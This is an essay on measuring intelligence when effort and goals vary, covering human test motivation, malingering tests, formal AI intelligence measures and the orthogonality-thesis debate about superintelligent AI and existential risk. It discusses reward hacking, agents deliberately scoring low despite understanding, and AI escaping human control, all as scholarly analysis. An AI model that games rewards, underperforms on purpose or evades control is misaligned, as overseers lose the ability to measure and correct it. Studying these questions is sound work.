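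Suppose a student has an even chance of correctly answering each of 40 four-option questions when she tries. If she tries on all of them, she will get about 20 right. If she rushes through ten and guesses, she can expect 17.5 right, with 15 from the 30 she tried and 2.5 from the guesses. An ordinary analysis would then give a lower estimate of her ability. The model with E estimates her ability from only the 30 serious answers.

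Ignoring a student's rushed answers works as long as her slow answers are serious and she wouldn't have failed the rushed questions anyway. A student who stares out of the window for a minute and then guesses is counted as having tried. If she rushes mainly on topics she never learned, ignoring those answers will overestimate her ability. So the model replaces the assumption that everyone tried on every question with a weaker assumption about how effort affects response times. This is a considerable improvement for tests of people, because we know roughly how fast they can read.

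Researchers can also measure motivation separately and remove its influence from the scores. In the second part of their paper, Duckworth and colleagues had observers watch 15 minutes of video of each of 251 boys taking an IQ test and rate how motivated he seemed. The researchers then split the scores statistically into a part linked to motivation and a remaining part they called intelligence. The full IQ scores accounted for 40.1 per cent of the differences in the boys' school performance, and the intelligence part alone accounted for 31.0 per cent. For employment in early adulthood, the figures were 5.0 and 1.6 per cent. These results did not involve Breuning's data, and the authors had no corrections to make to them when they retracted the paper. But the observers were watching the boys work on the questions, so a boy may have looked more motivated because he was doing well.

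A test that needs almost no knowledge can serve as a proxy for effort. In an American survey, more than 12,000 adolescents took a military aptitude test and, in the same session, a test that involved using a key to match words to four-digit numbers. The economist Carmit Segal argued that scores on the matching test mostly reflected how hard people tried. Duckworth and colleagues report that these scores predicted later earnings even after allowing for aptitude scores. If Segal is right, removing the effects of effort from a test will make it a purer measure of ability but a worse predictor of success in life.

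### Whether performance is ability times motivation

Psychologists who study work often say that performance equals ability multiplied by motivation. If this is true, ability produces no performance without motivation, and the same increase in motivation improves performance more in people with greater ability.

Chad Van Iddekinge and colleagues (2018) used a meta-analysis to test whether ability matters more to performance when people are motivated. They compared a model that adds the effects of ability and motivation with one that also includes an interaction, in which the effect of each depends on the other. For job performance, the additive effects accounted for about 91 per cent of the explained variation and the interaction for about 9 per cent. When there was an interaction, it did not consistently take the predicted form. They concluded that the effects of ability and motivation are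 mostly additive.

The 9 per cent by itself is weak evidence against multiplication. Suppose that performance is exactly A × M, and that ability A and motivation M vary independently around an average of 1, typically by 0.2. If we write A = 1 + x and M = 1 + y, then:

A × M = 1 + x + y + xy

The variances of x and y are each 0.2 squared, or 0.04, and the variance of their interaction, xy, is 0.04 × 0.04 = 0.0016. The interaction therefore makes up only about 2 per cent of the total variance, even though the true relationship is a pure product. Among people who are all reasonably able and reasonably motivated, multiplying ability by motivation gives almost the same predictions as adding them. The inconsistent form of the interactions is better evidence against the product than their small size.

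Addition also fails at the extremes. A brilliant student who leaves every answer blank gets no marks, but a simple sum of ability and effort would still predict some. Bates's second study suggests that once a person is concentrating, more determination may not help them see the answer. Effort probably matters a great deal up to some point and much less beyond it, so no single formula of either kind is likely to hold everywhere.

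### Scores worse than guessing

Some people don't care how they do on a test, and others want to do badly. Someone who claims compensation for a head injury, for example, may gain from appearing to have lost his memory. Psychologists check for this with symptom validity tests, which look difficult but are easy even for most people with real memory problems. In one widely used version, the Test of Memory Malingering, the person sees 50 drawings and then picks out each one from a pair. Most patients with brain injuries get nearly all of them right, so a score below 45 usually makes examiners suspicious.

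A score of 40 is suspicious only compared with real patients' scores, and an unusual patient might get it honestly. Very low scores are stronger evidence. A person with no memory of the drawings has to guess, and guessing gives 25 correct answers on average, with a standard deviation of about 3.5. The probability of getting k or fewer right is the sum, from i = 0 to k, of the number of ways to choose i items out of 50, divided by 2^50. For k = 15 this is about 0.3 per cent, so a more likely explanation than luck is that the person recognised many of the drawings and deliberately chose the wrong ones. Researchers have since tried the same test on language models.

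The score also gives a rough idea of how much the person remembers. If he recognised 20 drawings, deliberately got all of those wrong and guessed the other 30, he would get about 15 right. But he may have recognised all 50 and chosen to get 35 wrong, so 20 is closer to a minimum than to an estimate of his memory. The examiner can treat the low score as evidence of ability only by drawing a conclusion about what the person was trying to do.

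A low score can still result from bad luck or misunderstanding. If 1,000 people with no memory of the drawings took the test, about three would score 15 or lower. A person who thought he was supposed to point to the new drawing in each pair would score close to zero without any wish to deceive. On questions about facts, a person with a mistaken belief can also be wrong more often than chance while trying his best. Using drawings that the person has just seen largely avoids this problem.

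A below-chance score is strong evidence that someone is hiding knowledge, but a score at or above chance doesn't rule this out. A person who pretends to have forgotten can get 25 right and look like someone guessing, or aim for 35 and score above chance.

### How large the confound is

We use test scores to judge what people could do on other occasions, when they may care more or less, so hardly anyone wants to count effort on a test as part of the ability it measures. One could deny that effort is a confound by taking literally the psychologist Edwin Boring's 1923 statement that intelligence is what the tests test. On that view, whatever effort contributes to a score is part of intelligence, and Gneezy and colleagues made American students better at mathematics by offering them money.

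The evidence that motivation is a small confound comes mainly from adults who volunteer for research. In both the trials by Bates and Gignac and the corrected figures from Duckworth and colleagues, incentives raised scores by around 2.5 IQ points, which Warne notes is within the margin of error of most tests. On this evidence, one can usually treat a willing adult's score as a measure of ability, because most of these people seem to try hard enough. The score still depends on effort, and Warne himself says that a bored person who answers at random will do terribly.

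A small average can also hide large individual errors. If one person in 20 gave up and lost 30 points while everyone else tried, the average loss would be only 1.5 points, but the tester would underestimate that person by 30. Those who think the confound is large can also point to the American students, whose scores improved substantially although they had no chance to learn anything new. Duckworth and colleagues' study of the 251 boys is weaker evidence for the same view. In schools and other settings where the result doesn't matter to the test-taker, ranking people or countries by ability from scores alone is risky.

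The two views are compatible if added effort raises scores a lot when effort is low and little when it is already high. How far a score is independent of motivation would then depend on who took the test and why. A tester can safely assume that a willing volunteer is making an honest attempt, but has to test for one when examining a man who is suing over a head injury.

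## Intelligence defined as the power to achieve goals

Psychologists usually treat a test-taker's aims as something that can distort a measure of ability, but the best-known mathematical definition of intelligence in AI research makes goals part of what it measures. In *Universal Intelligence*, the computer scientists Legg and Hutter (2007) compared dozens of earlier definitions and condensed them into one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." They then turned this into a formula that applies to anything that can receive information and act on it, whether a person, a dog or a program.

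### Building the measure

The formula starts with an agent and an environment that take turns affecting each other. The agent, written π, is a policy (a rule for choosing actions). The environment, written μ, assigns a probability to each perception the agent might have next. Each perception consists of an observation, such as "cold" or "warm", and a reward, a number from 0 to 1 indicating how good the agent's current situation is.

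Legg and Hutter illustrate this with a game in which a player guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show. The player is the agent, the guesses are its actions, the fallen coins are the observation, and a right guess earns a reward of 1. Fair coins show one head half the time and each of the other results a quarter of the time, so the best policy is always to guess one. If the coins are biased, an intelligent agent will notice after a while and change its guess.

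To score an agent in one environment we have to add up its rewards over time, and there is more than one way to do it. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 on every turn, while another explores for 80 turns at an average of 0.2 and then earns 1.0 on every turn. After 100 turns the first has about 90 and the second has 36. After 1,000 turns the first has about 900 and the second has 936. Which of them did better depends on how much we care about later rewards, and that is a matter of preference. Legg and Hutter did not want to fix such a preference themselves, so they consider only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1. Each environment then has its own degree of patience built in. The value of agent π in environment μ is simply the total reward it can expect:

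V(π, μ) = E(r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + …) ≤ 1

The guessing game meets this condition if a right guess earns 1/2 in the first round, 1/4 in the second and so on. With fair coins, the value is then 1/2 for always guessing one head and 1/4 for always guessing two.

Legg and Hutter use "a wide range of environments" to mean every environment of this kind that a computer could simulate. There are infinitely many, so they cannot all count equally, and simpler ones get more weight. Legg and Hutter measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, K, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces a given thing on a chosen computer, the reference machine. A string of a trillion zeros has a low K because a short loop can print it, while a long record of coin tosses almost always has a high K because no program much shorter than the record can print it. An environment's weight is 2^(−K), so each additional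 bit halves it. An environment whose shortest program is 10 bits long has a weight of 1/1,024, and one whose shortest program is 20 bits long has a weight of about one in a million.

An agent's universal intelligence, written with the Greek letter upsilon, is the weighted sum of its values in all these environments:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

These weights favour simple environments because of Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. Someone who sees the numbers 2, 4, 6, 8 should predict 10, although a more complex polynomial also fits all four and gives 58 next. With these weights, an agent that expects simple patterns will do better on average than one that doesn't.

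The chess computer Deep Blue would have a very low Υ, because it can only play chess, which is one environment with a small weight. It would score lower than a crude program that keeps a table of which actions have brought reward in which situations. AIXI, an ideal agent that Hutter had defined earlier, has the highest score. It considers every computable environment that fits its experience so far and takes the action with the highest expected reward. Nobody can build AIXI or calculate Υ exactly, because no program can compute K in every case. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), Legg and Veness made a practical test by running agents in environments generated by random programs.

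### Where the goal comes from

In the formula, the environment sets the goal through the reward it gives, and no term represents what the agent wants. Legg and Hutter say that the agent's goal is always to get as much reward as it can, but that earning it may mean winning a game in one environment and solving a puzzle in another. They compare this to training a dog, which always wants treats but has to perform whichever trick the trainer has chosen to reward.

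The trainer relies on the dog's wanting the treat, and Legg and Hutter similarly rely on the agent's pursuing the reward. Υ is independent of motivation by definition, since every policy has a value of Υ, including one that prints the digits of a constant and ignores everything around it. But Υ measures the ability to achieve goals only if the agent pursues the reward. In the guessing game, an agent that has worked out exactly how the coins behave, but guesses two heads every time for reasons of its own, gets the same value as an agent that has worked out nothing and makes the same guesses.

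Legg and Hutter allow that an agent might be intelligent in an abstract sense while having no objective, or no desire to affect its environment. They set this possibility aside because the agent's intelligence would be unobservable and "of no practical consequence". They had made the same point earlier in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* (2006).

Intelligence can exist without being observable, as Tolman's unfed rats showed. An agent may also have an objective other than the rewarded one. Its intelligence could be obvious to anyone who knew that objective, but Υ would still not measure it.

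Legg and Hutter recognised that locating the reward in the environment was a simplification. The universe does not assign rewards to particular agents, and when a person touches something hot, the pain is the person's own response. A more accurate model, they write, would include a separate goal system that reads the state of the environment and rewards the agent. They made this system part of the environment for simplicity and to avoid giving the agent complete control over its rewards. With that control, the agent could give itself the maximum reward all the time, which they liken to taking drugs.

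Legg and Hutter use rewards because they didn't want to assume that a machine understands instructions. Like an animal in an experiment, the agent has to discover both what earns reward and how to get it, so a low score may reflect a failure at either.

### Success by the agent's own standard

In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky began with the agent's own preferences instead. We rank all possible outcomes by how much the agent prefers them, see which outcome occurred, and count how many are at least as good by that ranking. The agent's optimisation power is then:

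power in bits = log₂ (number of possible outcomes / number at least as good as the actual one)

An agent that reaches an outcome in the best 1/1,024 of possible outcomes has exerted 10 bits of power, and one that reaches the best millionth has exerted about 20. If the outcomes were not equally likely to begin with, we use their probabilities instead of counting them. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), which reviews several such proposals, describes these as the probabilities we would assign if the agent did nothing or took some default action.

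The result can change greatly with the ranking. Suppose a mother plays a board game with her young son and wants him to win narrowly. Out of 1,024 possible endings, she brings about the one she wanted most, so by her own ranking she has exerted 10 bits. An onlooker who assumes she wants to win by as much as possible might rank the same ending 1,000th and credit her with about 0.03 bits.

Optimisation power measures how well an agent achieves one specified goal, so to use it for an agent's own goal, we have to know what that goal is. Yudkowsky proposes using some of the evidence to infer what the agent prefers and some to infer how powerful it is, then testing both inferences by predicting what happens next. Without such a test, the measure would be useless. If 30 coin tosses gave a random-looking sequence, one could always say that some mind wanted exactly that sequence and credit it with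 30 bits of optimisation power, just as one can find a reward that makes any given policy optimal. Yudkowsky therefore says we should assume a mind with preferences only if doing so improves our predictions by more than it complicates our theory.

He distinguished optimisation power in one area from intelligence, which he described as efficient optimisation across many areas. Commenters on the post noted that wealth also lets people reach unlikely outcomes, and that the measure ignores how many attempts an agent needed.

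Success at one goal is also weak evidence of general ability because a fixed sequence of actions can sometimes achieve it. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (Alexander, 2019) proves that, when agents and environments involve no chance, for any agent in any one environment, a second agent can earn the same total reward while ignoring everything it perceives, by repeating the first agent's actions in order. A recording of a grandmaster's moves will beat an opponent who plays as before, but fails as soon as the opponent tries something new. Legg and Hutter make a related point with a story about a stranger who gives you a $10 note each time you say yes, but will shoot you if you say yes the thirteenth time. Someone too dim to see the pattern might say no the thirteenth time and live, but we wouldn't call that answer intelligent.

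Both cases favour a goal-averaged measure, which scores an agent on many goals, weights the scores and adds them. Υ is a measure of this kind, although its goals are hidden inside its environments. Goertzel (2010), in *Toward a Formal Characterization of Real-World General Intelligence*, gave goals weights of their own. Leaving out a term for time, his measure is:

Π(π) = Σ ν(μ) × γ(g, μ) × V(π, μ, g)

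Here ν(μ) is the weight of environment μ, γ(g, μ) is the weight of goal g in that environment, and V is how well the agent achieves g there. For example, finding water could count for a lot in a desert and for little beside a lake. Goertzel wanted to describe people and practical AI systems, which have some generality but specialise in certain goals and surroundings. In *The General Theory of General Intelligence* (2021) he connects intelligence with achieving complex goals in complex environments, whereas Legg and Hutter's weights favour simple environments. But somebody other than the agent still chooses the goals in Goertzel's sum, and the agent may have none of them.

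### Three agents and three goals

Suppose an evaluator gives each of three agents the same three goals in turn, weighted 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. Agent A pursues whichever goal it is given. Agent B always pursues the first goal, and agent C tries to get as little reward as possible.

| Agent | Goal 1 (weight 1/2) | Goal 2 (weight 1/4) | Goal 3 (weight 1/4) | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
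| B | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A is the most intelligent by the average, but B is perfect at its only goal and beats A on a measure indexed to that goal. B earned its two scores of 0.2 on the other goals while pursuing the first, so they are little evidence of how well it would do if it pursued them. Perhaps it would reach 0.9 on each, and making it willing to take on new goals, with no other change, would raise its average to 0.95. Or perhaps B has a talent for the first goal alone and would still get 0.2. As long as B pursues only the first goal, its average is 0.6 in both cases.

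Agent C may know as much as an agent that gets full marks. Leike and Hutter (2015) point out in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that scoring very low on Υ is just as hard as scoring very high. If an agent that minimises the reward it receives is given 1 − r in place of each reward r, it will maximise r. The example assumes that an agent this capable could aim to minimise reward, which the orthogonality thesis, a general claim about intelligence and goals, would allow.

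With only three goals, C's score of zero is ambiguous, because a brick would also score zero if the goals were to write a novel, win a chess game and cure a disease. Low scores are harder to get on the full measure. For every environment that rewards some behaviour, another rewards avoiding it, and a brick will do well in some of those. Even the best minimiser can't score exactly zero on the full measure, because some environments give reward whatever the agent does, and no agent can score exactly 1, because others never give any.

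Legg and Veness made the rewards in their test symmetric. Rewards range from −100 to 100, and each program runs once as written and once with the sign of every reward reversed. An agent that acts at random therefore averages zero. So does any agent whose actions don't depend on the rewards, because it behaves the same way in both versions and loses in one what it gains in the other. A brilliant agent that ignores the rewards and pursues its own aim would score the same as one that acts at random. A reward minimiser would get a strongly negative score, which would reveal its ability much as a below-chance score can reveal a person feigning memory loss.

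Alexander also considers an agent that pursues reward only until its total reaches a certain level, then skips every later turn. If rewards are never negative, stopping early can't earn more than continuing, so this agent never counts as more intelligent than the same agent without the limit. If rewards can also be negative, the agent that stops may keep modest gains that the other goes on to lose. Alexander concludes that which of the two is more intelligent should then depend on how averse to risk we are. The agent's score would therefore depend on the evaluator's attitude to risk, even if the agent's own attitude is different.

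### Choosing the weights

A score averaged over goals depends less on any one goal, but it still depends on how the goals are weighted. In the example, B overtakes A, with no change in either agent, if the weight of the first goal rises above 5/8 and the other two share the rest.

The reference machine determines the weights in Legg and Hutter's measure, because an environment that needs a long program on one machine may need only a short one on another. Legg and Veness note that a machine resembling the programming language Lisp would favour environments that are easy to describe with lists, and one resembling Prolog would favour those with logical rules. Hibbard (2008) showed that the measure is biased unless one restricts the choice of machine. Legg and Hutter had conceded that the choice could change which of two agents scores higher. They expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent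 agents, as long as the machine was simple, but had no elegant solution.

Leike and Hutter later showed how large the effect can be. One can choose a reference machine that puts 99.9 per cent of the weight on a single environment, in which one opening action leads to full reward for ever and the other leads to none. Every agent then scores above 0.999 or below 0.001, depending only on its first action. With other machines, AIXI itself scores close to the minimum, or a policy of doing nothing scores close to the maximum. Hutter had invented both AIXI and the measure's mathematical basis, but he and Leike concluded that the score is entirely subjective.

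Such machines are contrived, and one could exclude them by allowing only machines that an ordinary machine can imitate with a short program. Leike and Hutter think this only moves the problem, because someone then has to decide which machine is ordinary. In practice, an evaluator can pick weights that match the intended use. Legg and Veness suggest that a machine that closely resembled the real world would give each challenge about the weight it has in reality. That would be a sensible basis for a test, but the resulting scale would not be universal.

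Even with an ordinary reference machine, Legg and Hutter's measure is strongly biased towards simple environments. Alexander observes that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet an agent's results in the simpler ones determine nearly all of its score. Hibbard adds that lucky early actions in very simple environments can outweigh good choices in hard ones. Legg and Hutter can answer that an intelligent agent ought to expect simplicity. The economists Dominitz and Manski (2025) reject that answer in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*. They know of no serious foundation for believing that simpler environments are more likely to be real, and they point out that people disagree widely about what counts as simple.

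Dominitz and Manski also note that a weighted average is only one of the ways decision theory, the mathematical study of choice, compares options under uncertainty. The maximin rule picks the option whose worst result is best. Agent A's worst result is 0.7, B's is 0.2 and C's is 0, so the rule picks A. The minimax-regret rule measures how far each option falls short of the best one available in each case, and picks the option whose largest shortfall is smallest. If A, B and C are the only options, A's largest shortfall is 0.3, B's is 0.5 and C's is 1.0, so this rule also picks A. Neither rule uses weights, which avoids the dispute over reference machines. But both still judge the agents by the evaluator's three goals, and penalize B and C for not pursuing them.

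Decision theory normally takes the decision-maker's goal as given. Dominitz and Manski therefore look for intelligence in an earlier step, when the decision-maker works out which situations she might be in. An intelligent decision-maker doesn't rule out possibilities on weak grounds or ignore good evidence. By this standard C could be as intelligent as A, because a realistic view of the world doesn't require any particular goal. This is probably the most promising way to define intelligence without goals, but Dominitz and Manski admit that "realistic" is vague. An evaluator who saw only C's choices would also find the definition hard to apply, because they could easily attribute C's deliberate failures to mistaken beliefs.

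### Efficiency in learning new skills

François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that skill is the wrong thing to measure. Developers can buy almost any level of skill at a known task by supplying enough training data or by building in the relevant knowledge, as Deep Blue's engineers did for chess. Chollet instead defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. In a much simplified form, his formula averages the following ratio over a range of tasks:

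generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

Priors are the relevant knowledge the system starts with, and experience is the information it receives while learning. Generalisation difficulty is high when the test situations differ greatly from those the system has met. Suppose two systems with the same initial knowledge reach the same standard at a new card game, one after 10 practice games and the other after 10,000. They are equally skilled, but the first is far more intelligent by Chollet's definition.

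Legg and Hutter quote an older version of the idea, from the psychologist Herbert Woodrow, who called intelligence "the capacity to acquire capacity". They note that Υ also gives fast learners higher scores, since slow learners miss rewards while they learn. But they didn't want to count computational efficiency. They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, we wouldn't call the rat more intelligent because its brain was smaller. This argument doesn't refute Chollet's ratio, which is based on information rather than brain size.

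Chollet's learning-based definition still needs a goal, even though a system can learn without wanting anything in particular. Each of his tasks has a scoring rule and a level of skill that the system has to reach. A system that masters the card game in 10 rounds and then loses on purpose never reaches that level, so it gets no credit for having learned quickly. In the puzzles that Chollet published with his definition, the solver studies a few pairs of coloured grids and has to produce the missing grid of a new pair, so a solver that sees the pattern but draws something else also fails.

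Motivation can distort a measure of learning efficiency in either direction. The rats that Tolman first rewarded with food on day 11 would count as very slow learners based on their day 10 scores. They would count as extremely fast learners based on their day 12 scores if only rewarded runs counted as experience.

Adding tasks doesn't solve this problem, whether we are measuring skill or the speed of acquiring it. If the evaluator added 100 new goals to the three-agent test, B would benefit less from happening to share the first goal, but C would fail all 100. The average score fairly measures what A can do, because A pursues whatever earns reward, but for B and C it mixes ability with willingness, however the goals are weighted.

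## Whether any level of intelligence can go with any goal

The example of agent C assumed that a highly capable agent could aim to earn as little reward as possible. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) defended a general version of this assumption, which he called the orthogonality thesis. He imagined a graph with intelligence on one axis and final goals on the other, and held that nearly every point represents an agent that could exist. A final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake. For example, a machine far more intelligent than any person might want only to count the grains of sand on Boracay, or to make as many paperclips as possible.

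Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean roughly "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning". He distinguishes this from rationality, which some philosophers take to include having sensible aims. Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future in the ordinary way but is indifferent to anything that will happen to him on a future Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight pain on Wednesday. Parfit thought this irrational. Bostrom takes no side, but points out that the man could still be an excellent planner and so, on this definition, highly intelligent.

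### The limits that defenders accept

Some combinations of intelligence and goals are impossible, and others don't last. Bostrom notes that complicated goals take up memory, so a very simple system may be unable to have them. A thermostat, for example, can't pursue world peace, because nothing in it could represent peace. An intelligent agent that urgently wanted to be stupid would act on that desire and soon stop being intelligent.

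Armstrong (2013), in *General Purpose Intelligence*, concedes that the thesis is false if taken literally. He excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence, and goals too complex to use, such as one that takes twenty years to look up each time the agent consults it. He claims that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any of the remaining goals. He does not try to show that a single agent could become more intelligent while its goals stayed the same, or change its goals freely at a fixed level of intelligence.

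Yudkowsky's *Orthogonality Thesis* limits the claim to goals that an agent could feasibly work out how to achieve. This excludes impossible goals, such as making the number of apples on a table both even and odd. The weak form of the thesis is that for any goal within this limit, some possible agent pursues it intelligently. In the strong form, the agent also needs no extra complexity and has no handicap beyond the difficulty of the goal itself. The strong form would be false if, for example, an agent that makes paperclips had to be slightly less intelligent to avoid noticing that paperclips are pointless.

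### Possible and likely combinations

Neither form of the claim is a prediction about what developers will build. Bostrom says in a footnote that a combination can be logically possible without being easy to produce, and Yudkowsky adds that some designs can be given only some goals. For instance, a computable version of AIXI can be given goals about its own sensory data, but not easily goals about how many diamonds there are in the world.

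Many readers have nonetheless taken the thesis to mean that intelligence and goals are statistically unrelated. The essay *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* reports a small poll in which 14 of 16 people chose that reading, although 10 of 13 answered a differently worded question by choosing the reading that any combination is merely possible. Even if every combination is possible, most highly intelligent AI will be friendly to people if nearly all developers want that and friendly AI is not much harder to build than any other kind. Natural selection also leaves many possible combinations unused. *Informal Safety Guarantees for Simulated Optimizers Through Extrapolation from Partial Simulations* (2024) gives the example of a species that aims at its own extinction, which could exist but is unlikely to evolve.

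Bostrom suggested that an AI with a simple goal like counting sand would be easier to create than one with human-like values. This is a claim about engineering difficulty, separate from whether any level of intelligence can go with any goal. If he is right, an AI's goal affects how likely people are to succeed in building it.

### Why a planner could take any goal

One argument for the thesis starts from David Hume's view that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without some desire. If he was right, an agent could learn everything about forests without coming to care about them, and more intelligence would not by itself bring new final goals. Bostrom argues that the thesis could be true even if Hume was wrong. An agent might have a standing desire strong enough to override whatever its beliefs motivate it to do, or it might become very intelligent without acquiring the beliefs that would motivate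 it. It might also be so alien that nothing in it corresponds to a belief or a desire.

A more direct argument describes how to construct the agent. Yudkowsky asks us to suppose that aliens offered a million dollars for every paperclip we made. We could work out how to make a great many without special difficulty. How many paperclips a plan would produce is a factual question, and the answer doesn't depend on what the person asking wants. A machine that could answer it for each plan, and then carried out the plan that would produce the most, would pursue paperclips without being paid.

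In the standard picture of a rational agent, the machine picks the action with the highest expected utility:

expected utility of an action = Σ P(outcome | action) × U(outcome)

The probabilities P contain everything the agent knows about the consequences of its actions, and the utilities U contain its goal. If U counts paperclips, the agent makes paperclips. If we change U to count stamps and leave P and the search for good actions alone, the agent makes stamps with the same skill. Armstrong says the thesis would be trivially true of an AI built this way.

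Neural networks and people are not built in this way, so Armstrong offers a construction that doesn't depend on how the intelligent part works. An Oracle is a superintelligent AI that accurately answers questions about the world. We could attach one to a human-level AI with some goal G. The human-level AI would ask what each of its options would lead to and choose the best one for G. Together they would be a superintelligent agent with goal G. Anyone who rejects the thesis must deny that an Oracle is possible or explain why its answers would be useful for only some goals. In practice, the argument also depends on the Oracle having no aims of its own that affect its answers.

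### How much the definition settles

Armstrong observes that the plausibility of the opposite view, that intelligence limits which goals an agent can have, depends on its wording. It sounds reasonable that all rational beings designed by humans would follow the same morality, but ridiculous that all highly efficient algorithms would carry out the same task. Bostrom's definition of intelligence is close to the second wording. It doesn't include goals, so an agent that plans brilliantly is no less intelligent for having a terrible goal. A philosopher who counts good judgment about goals as part of intelligence would consider it false by definition that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. Yudkowsky replies that a machine able to enclose a star and collect its energy has the same power whether or not we call it intelligent.

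The definition leaves open the factual question of whether an agent could have or acquire great planning skill without also having certain goals. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that completely separating intelligence from goals is unrealistic, because what an evolved organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. The philosopher Peter Railton has suggested that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to moral considerations may depend on each other, and cites the cognitive deficits of psychopaths in support. If he is right, AI that became generally intelligent would also tend to acquire moral abilities.

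Dung (2024, *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*) replies that moral abilities differ from moral goals. A superintelligence might write the best ethics papers in the world and still care only about paperclips. He adds that reinforcement learning can make systems excellent at maximising very different rewards, including badly chosen ones. Some game-playing systems have learned to collect points by moving in circles forever. This is good evidence that skill at games doesn't require one particular reward, but weaker evidence about goals, because an agent's goal may differ from what its designers rewarded, as it did for the agent that ignored the moved coin. Dung also leaves open whether many different rewards could produce skill at many complex real-world tasks.

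### Two senses of intelligence in one argument

The thesis became prominent as part of an argument that AI could destroy humanity. In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Müller and Cannon (2021) reconstruct the argument with two premises, first that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and second that any level of intelligence can go with any goals. They accept both premises but think "intelligence" means something different in each. The first is about general intelligence, like ours but greater, while the second is about instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good means to a given goal. If they are right, the conclusion doesn't follow from the premises.

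Müller and Cannon argue that using the general sense throughout doesn't help, because people can reflect on their goals and revise them, and a superintelligence should be able to do so too. They argue that using the instrumental sense throughout doesn't help either. Programs already play Go better than any person, but they are no threat to humanity, because they consider nothing beyond the board. A more dangerous program would have to realise that it can't win if someone turns it off, or that it could win by bribing its opponent. Müller and Cannon ask why a program able to think so broadly would never realise that some things matter more than winning at Go.

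Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, answers that an AI built to make paperclips could consider whether preserving ecosystems is a better goal and decide that it isn't. The AI would have to compare the two goals by some standard, and its only standard is the number of paperclips. By that standard, keeping its goal is nearly always better. Häggström describes an exception in which a more powerful AI threatens to destroy every paperclip unless the first AI adopts the goal of preserving ecosystems, and promises to maintain 10^17 paperclips if it does. The first AI then changes its goal because doing so leads to more paperclips. Häggström concludes that all of this reasoning is instrumental, so both premises of the argument for existential risk from AI can use "intelligence" in the instrumental sense.

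His reply shows that broad reasoning need not lead to better goals, but it is less convincing as a prediction that goals will stay fixed. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025) argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. An agent that abandons a goal no longer has it, so it isn't neglecting the means to any goal it has. If this is right, a perfectly good planner might drop its goal for no instrumental reason. But another might keep its goal, and the orthogonality thesis only requires that such an agent be possible.

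### If there are moral facts

Moral realists believe that some things are right or wrong whatever anyone thinks. *The orthogonality thesis is not obviously true* (2023) argues that, if they are correct, a sufficiently intelligent and rational agent would see what is worth pursuing and pursue it. Häggström, who is sceptical, points out that this also requires that any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover the moral facts, and that knowing them compels it to act on them. He calls realism combined with these two conditions the Moral Realism Tall Order, and admits that his defence of fixed goals is partly circular because it assumes the combination is false.

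The last of these conditions is a strong form of moral internalism, the view that moral judgments necessarily motivate the person who makes them. In a 2020 survey, about 65 per cent of specialists in the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned towards realism, and about 41 per cent towards internalism. Dung argues that even strong internalism would not make a superintelligence behave well. Internalists usually say that people who discuss morality expertly but don't care about it are not making sincere moral judgments. They could also say that a machine that called killing wrong and then killed everyone had not made a sincere moral judgment.

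*The domain of orthogonality* objects that self-motivating moral truths would still rule out a large part of Bostrom's graph. Bostrom replies that an agent might plan perfectly but lack some further faculty needed to grasp those truths. This reply is consistent, but it excludes moral understanding from intelligence, so it would fail if planning well among people turned out to require moral understanding. Moral realism alone settles little either way. *Against Coercion* (2026) is sympathetic to the idea that AI could discover moral truths, but it gives humans and AI only "a decent chance" of agreeing on values if realism is true.

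### Neither independent nor identical

In *The Obliqueness Thesis*, Jessica Taylor (2024) rejects both the strong form of orthogonality and its opposite, "diagonality", the view that final goals converge to a single point as intelligence increases. She thinks greater intelligence tends to change an agent's values without giving all agents the same ones.

One of Taylor's arguments is that a goal has to refer to things the agent believes exist. As the agent learns more, its account of what exists changes, and an old goal may no longer have a clear meaning. For example, people who value free will sometimes have this difficulty when they study physics. The agent can translate the goal into its new terms, but Taylor knows of no satisfactory general method for doing so, and she thinks the choice between translations is more like a preference than a question reason can settle.

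Another argument concerns program length. Taylor takes the strong form to imply roughly that:

length of agent ≈ length of intelligence + length of goal + a constant

Suppose describing the intelligent part takes 1,000 bits and describing the goal alone takes 200, but 150 of those 200 describe concepts that the intelligent part already contains. Ignoring the constant, describing the whole agent then takes about 1,050 bits instead of 1,200. If shorter programs are more probable, as in Legg and Hutter's weighting of environments, this goal is much more likely to occur with that kind of intelligence than an equally long goal that shares nothing with it.

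Taylor also doubts that a powerful system would keep its predictions and goals in separate parts. A system that searches through huge numbers of programs for good predictors may find one that has its own goals and shapes its predictions to serve them. This is a problem for Armstrong's Oracle in practice, though it doesn't prove that every Oracle would fail.

These arguments count mainly against the strong form. A commenter on Taylor's essay argued that the weak form still holds, since an arbitrarily intelligent agent could pursue any coherent goal stated in terms that closely match reality. No one knows how much intelligence constrains goals. Taylor puts the angle between them at 3 degrees, which is almost diagonal, but admits it is unclear what the number measures. The commenter suspects 60. Häggström also allows for an intermediate case, in which the goals of self-revising agents settle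 at one of several stable points. Yudkowsky reports that the AI researcher Paul Christiano gives some probability to a similar idea, and that the stable goals might not include human-friendly ones.

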